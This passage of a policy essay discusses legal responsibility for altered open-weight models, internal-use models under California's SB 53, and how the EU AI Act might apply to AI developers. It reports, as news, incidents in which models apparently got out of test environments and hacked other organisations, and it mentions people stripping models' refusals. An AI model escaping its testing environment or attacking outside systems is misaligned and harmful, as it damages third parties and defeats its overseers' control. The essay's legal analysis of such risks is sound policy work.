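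A developer can often predict that a change will happen without predicting who will make it. Suppose 1,000 people have the skill to remove a model's refusals, and each has an independent 1% chance of removing them and publishing the result. The chance that none does is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Since thousands of altered copies already exist, a developer that releases a capable open model can hardly call another one unforeseeable.

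It is much harder to foresee what a well-funded team might add with a new method. Responsibility could therefore depend on what a developer can reasonably test before release, as OpenAI did when it tested worst-case versions of gpt-oss-120b. A developer that skipped such a test would have a weak excuse if a cheap, well-known change made its model dangerous, while one that tested carefully would have a much better defence if the danger came from a method nobody knew about.

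Fault may also depend on which other models people could already download. If an equally capable open model existed, one more release might add little danger. SB 1047 partly allowed for this by excluding harms that the developer had not caused or materially enabled. But a court would have struggled to decide how much one model had contributed to an attack, especially if the attacker had left no record of using it.

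### Models used only inside a company

A developer can also use a less-constrained version internally without releasing it. SB 53 addresses this more directly than it addresses derivatives. A large developer's framework must cover the catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight (DLA Piper, 2025). According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers must also report their assessments of internal use to the California Office of Emergency Services. These duties would apply to an unreleased version, but they mainly require the company to examine and report its own risks.

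The European Commission may soon test how far the AI Act reaches. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of the two companies, possibly in December 2026 or January 2027. They concern models that got out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

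According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because they happened during testing. The Act exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. The second exemption fits a developer's internal tests better, since a company that plans to sell a model is rarely developing it solely for research.

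The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which could help the Commission. The companies could argue that they never planned such a test and that Anthropic's models were online by mistake. The Commission could reply that the models did reach real systems, whatever the testers intended. The Act's wording doesn't clearly settle whether an accidental connection turns a laboratory test into a real-world one.

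The Commission can also point to the duty to assess systemic risks, which its FAQ says include risks from a model's development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is strongest for a version of a model already on sale. The Commission treats all of a developer's work on one base as the same model, so it could argue that such a version is past the pre-market stage. The lawyers' reading of the exemption seems stronger for a model that has its own pre-training run and that nobody outside the company has used.

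The Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it, beyond testing, for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes, but it doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. A developer therefore can't assume that a powerful model falls outside the Act just because customers never use it directly.

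*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that scientists who share their work on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face may be liable under the Act. An academic who published an altered copy of a model could therefore lose the Act's research exemption, though under the one-third test they would usually still not have a provider's duties.

### What rules on hosts, releases and original developers could reach

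Even if the rules covered every small modification, regulators would still have to find the person responsible, who may be anonymous or live outside the EU. The Act's definition of supplying a model on the market also requires a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gives away an altered copy might fall outside it wherever the threshold for modifications is set. A fine would not remove copies that other people had already made.

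Rules for hosting sites could cover altered models even when nobody can identify who made them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to another company's site is the model's provider, and the site is not. A separate rule could require large sites to check who uploads the most capable models, run a short refusal test on each of those models, and respond to reports of dangerous copies. Sites would still have to decide which altered models to allow, as the dispute over Hugging Face's policy shows. People who can alter a model themselves could get around the rule.

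*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to keep a model off the EU market as an urgent interim measure, even before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Such an order might prevent an irreversible release if the developer had not yet published the weights anywhere. If the developer had already published them in another country, Europeans could still obtain copies.

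Access to a model can also be limited after release if its weights are private, as when the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026. The government would have had no comparable way to restrict copies of GLM-5.3 that people had already downloaded.

Rules for original developers could address small modifications before anyone makes them. A regulator could require worst-case tests of any highly capable model before its weights become public, and forbid release if cheap, known methods pushed the model past a fixed level of danger. For closed models, it could require developers that sell fine-tuning to test each customer's version before running it. The EU's guidelines already let open-source licences include safety-related limits on use, but testing before release also protects against people who would ignore those limits, because the weights of a model that failed would not be released.
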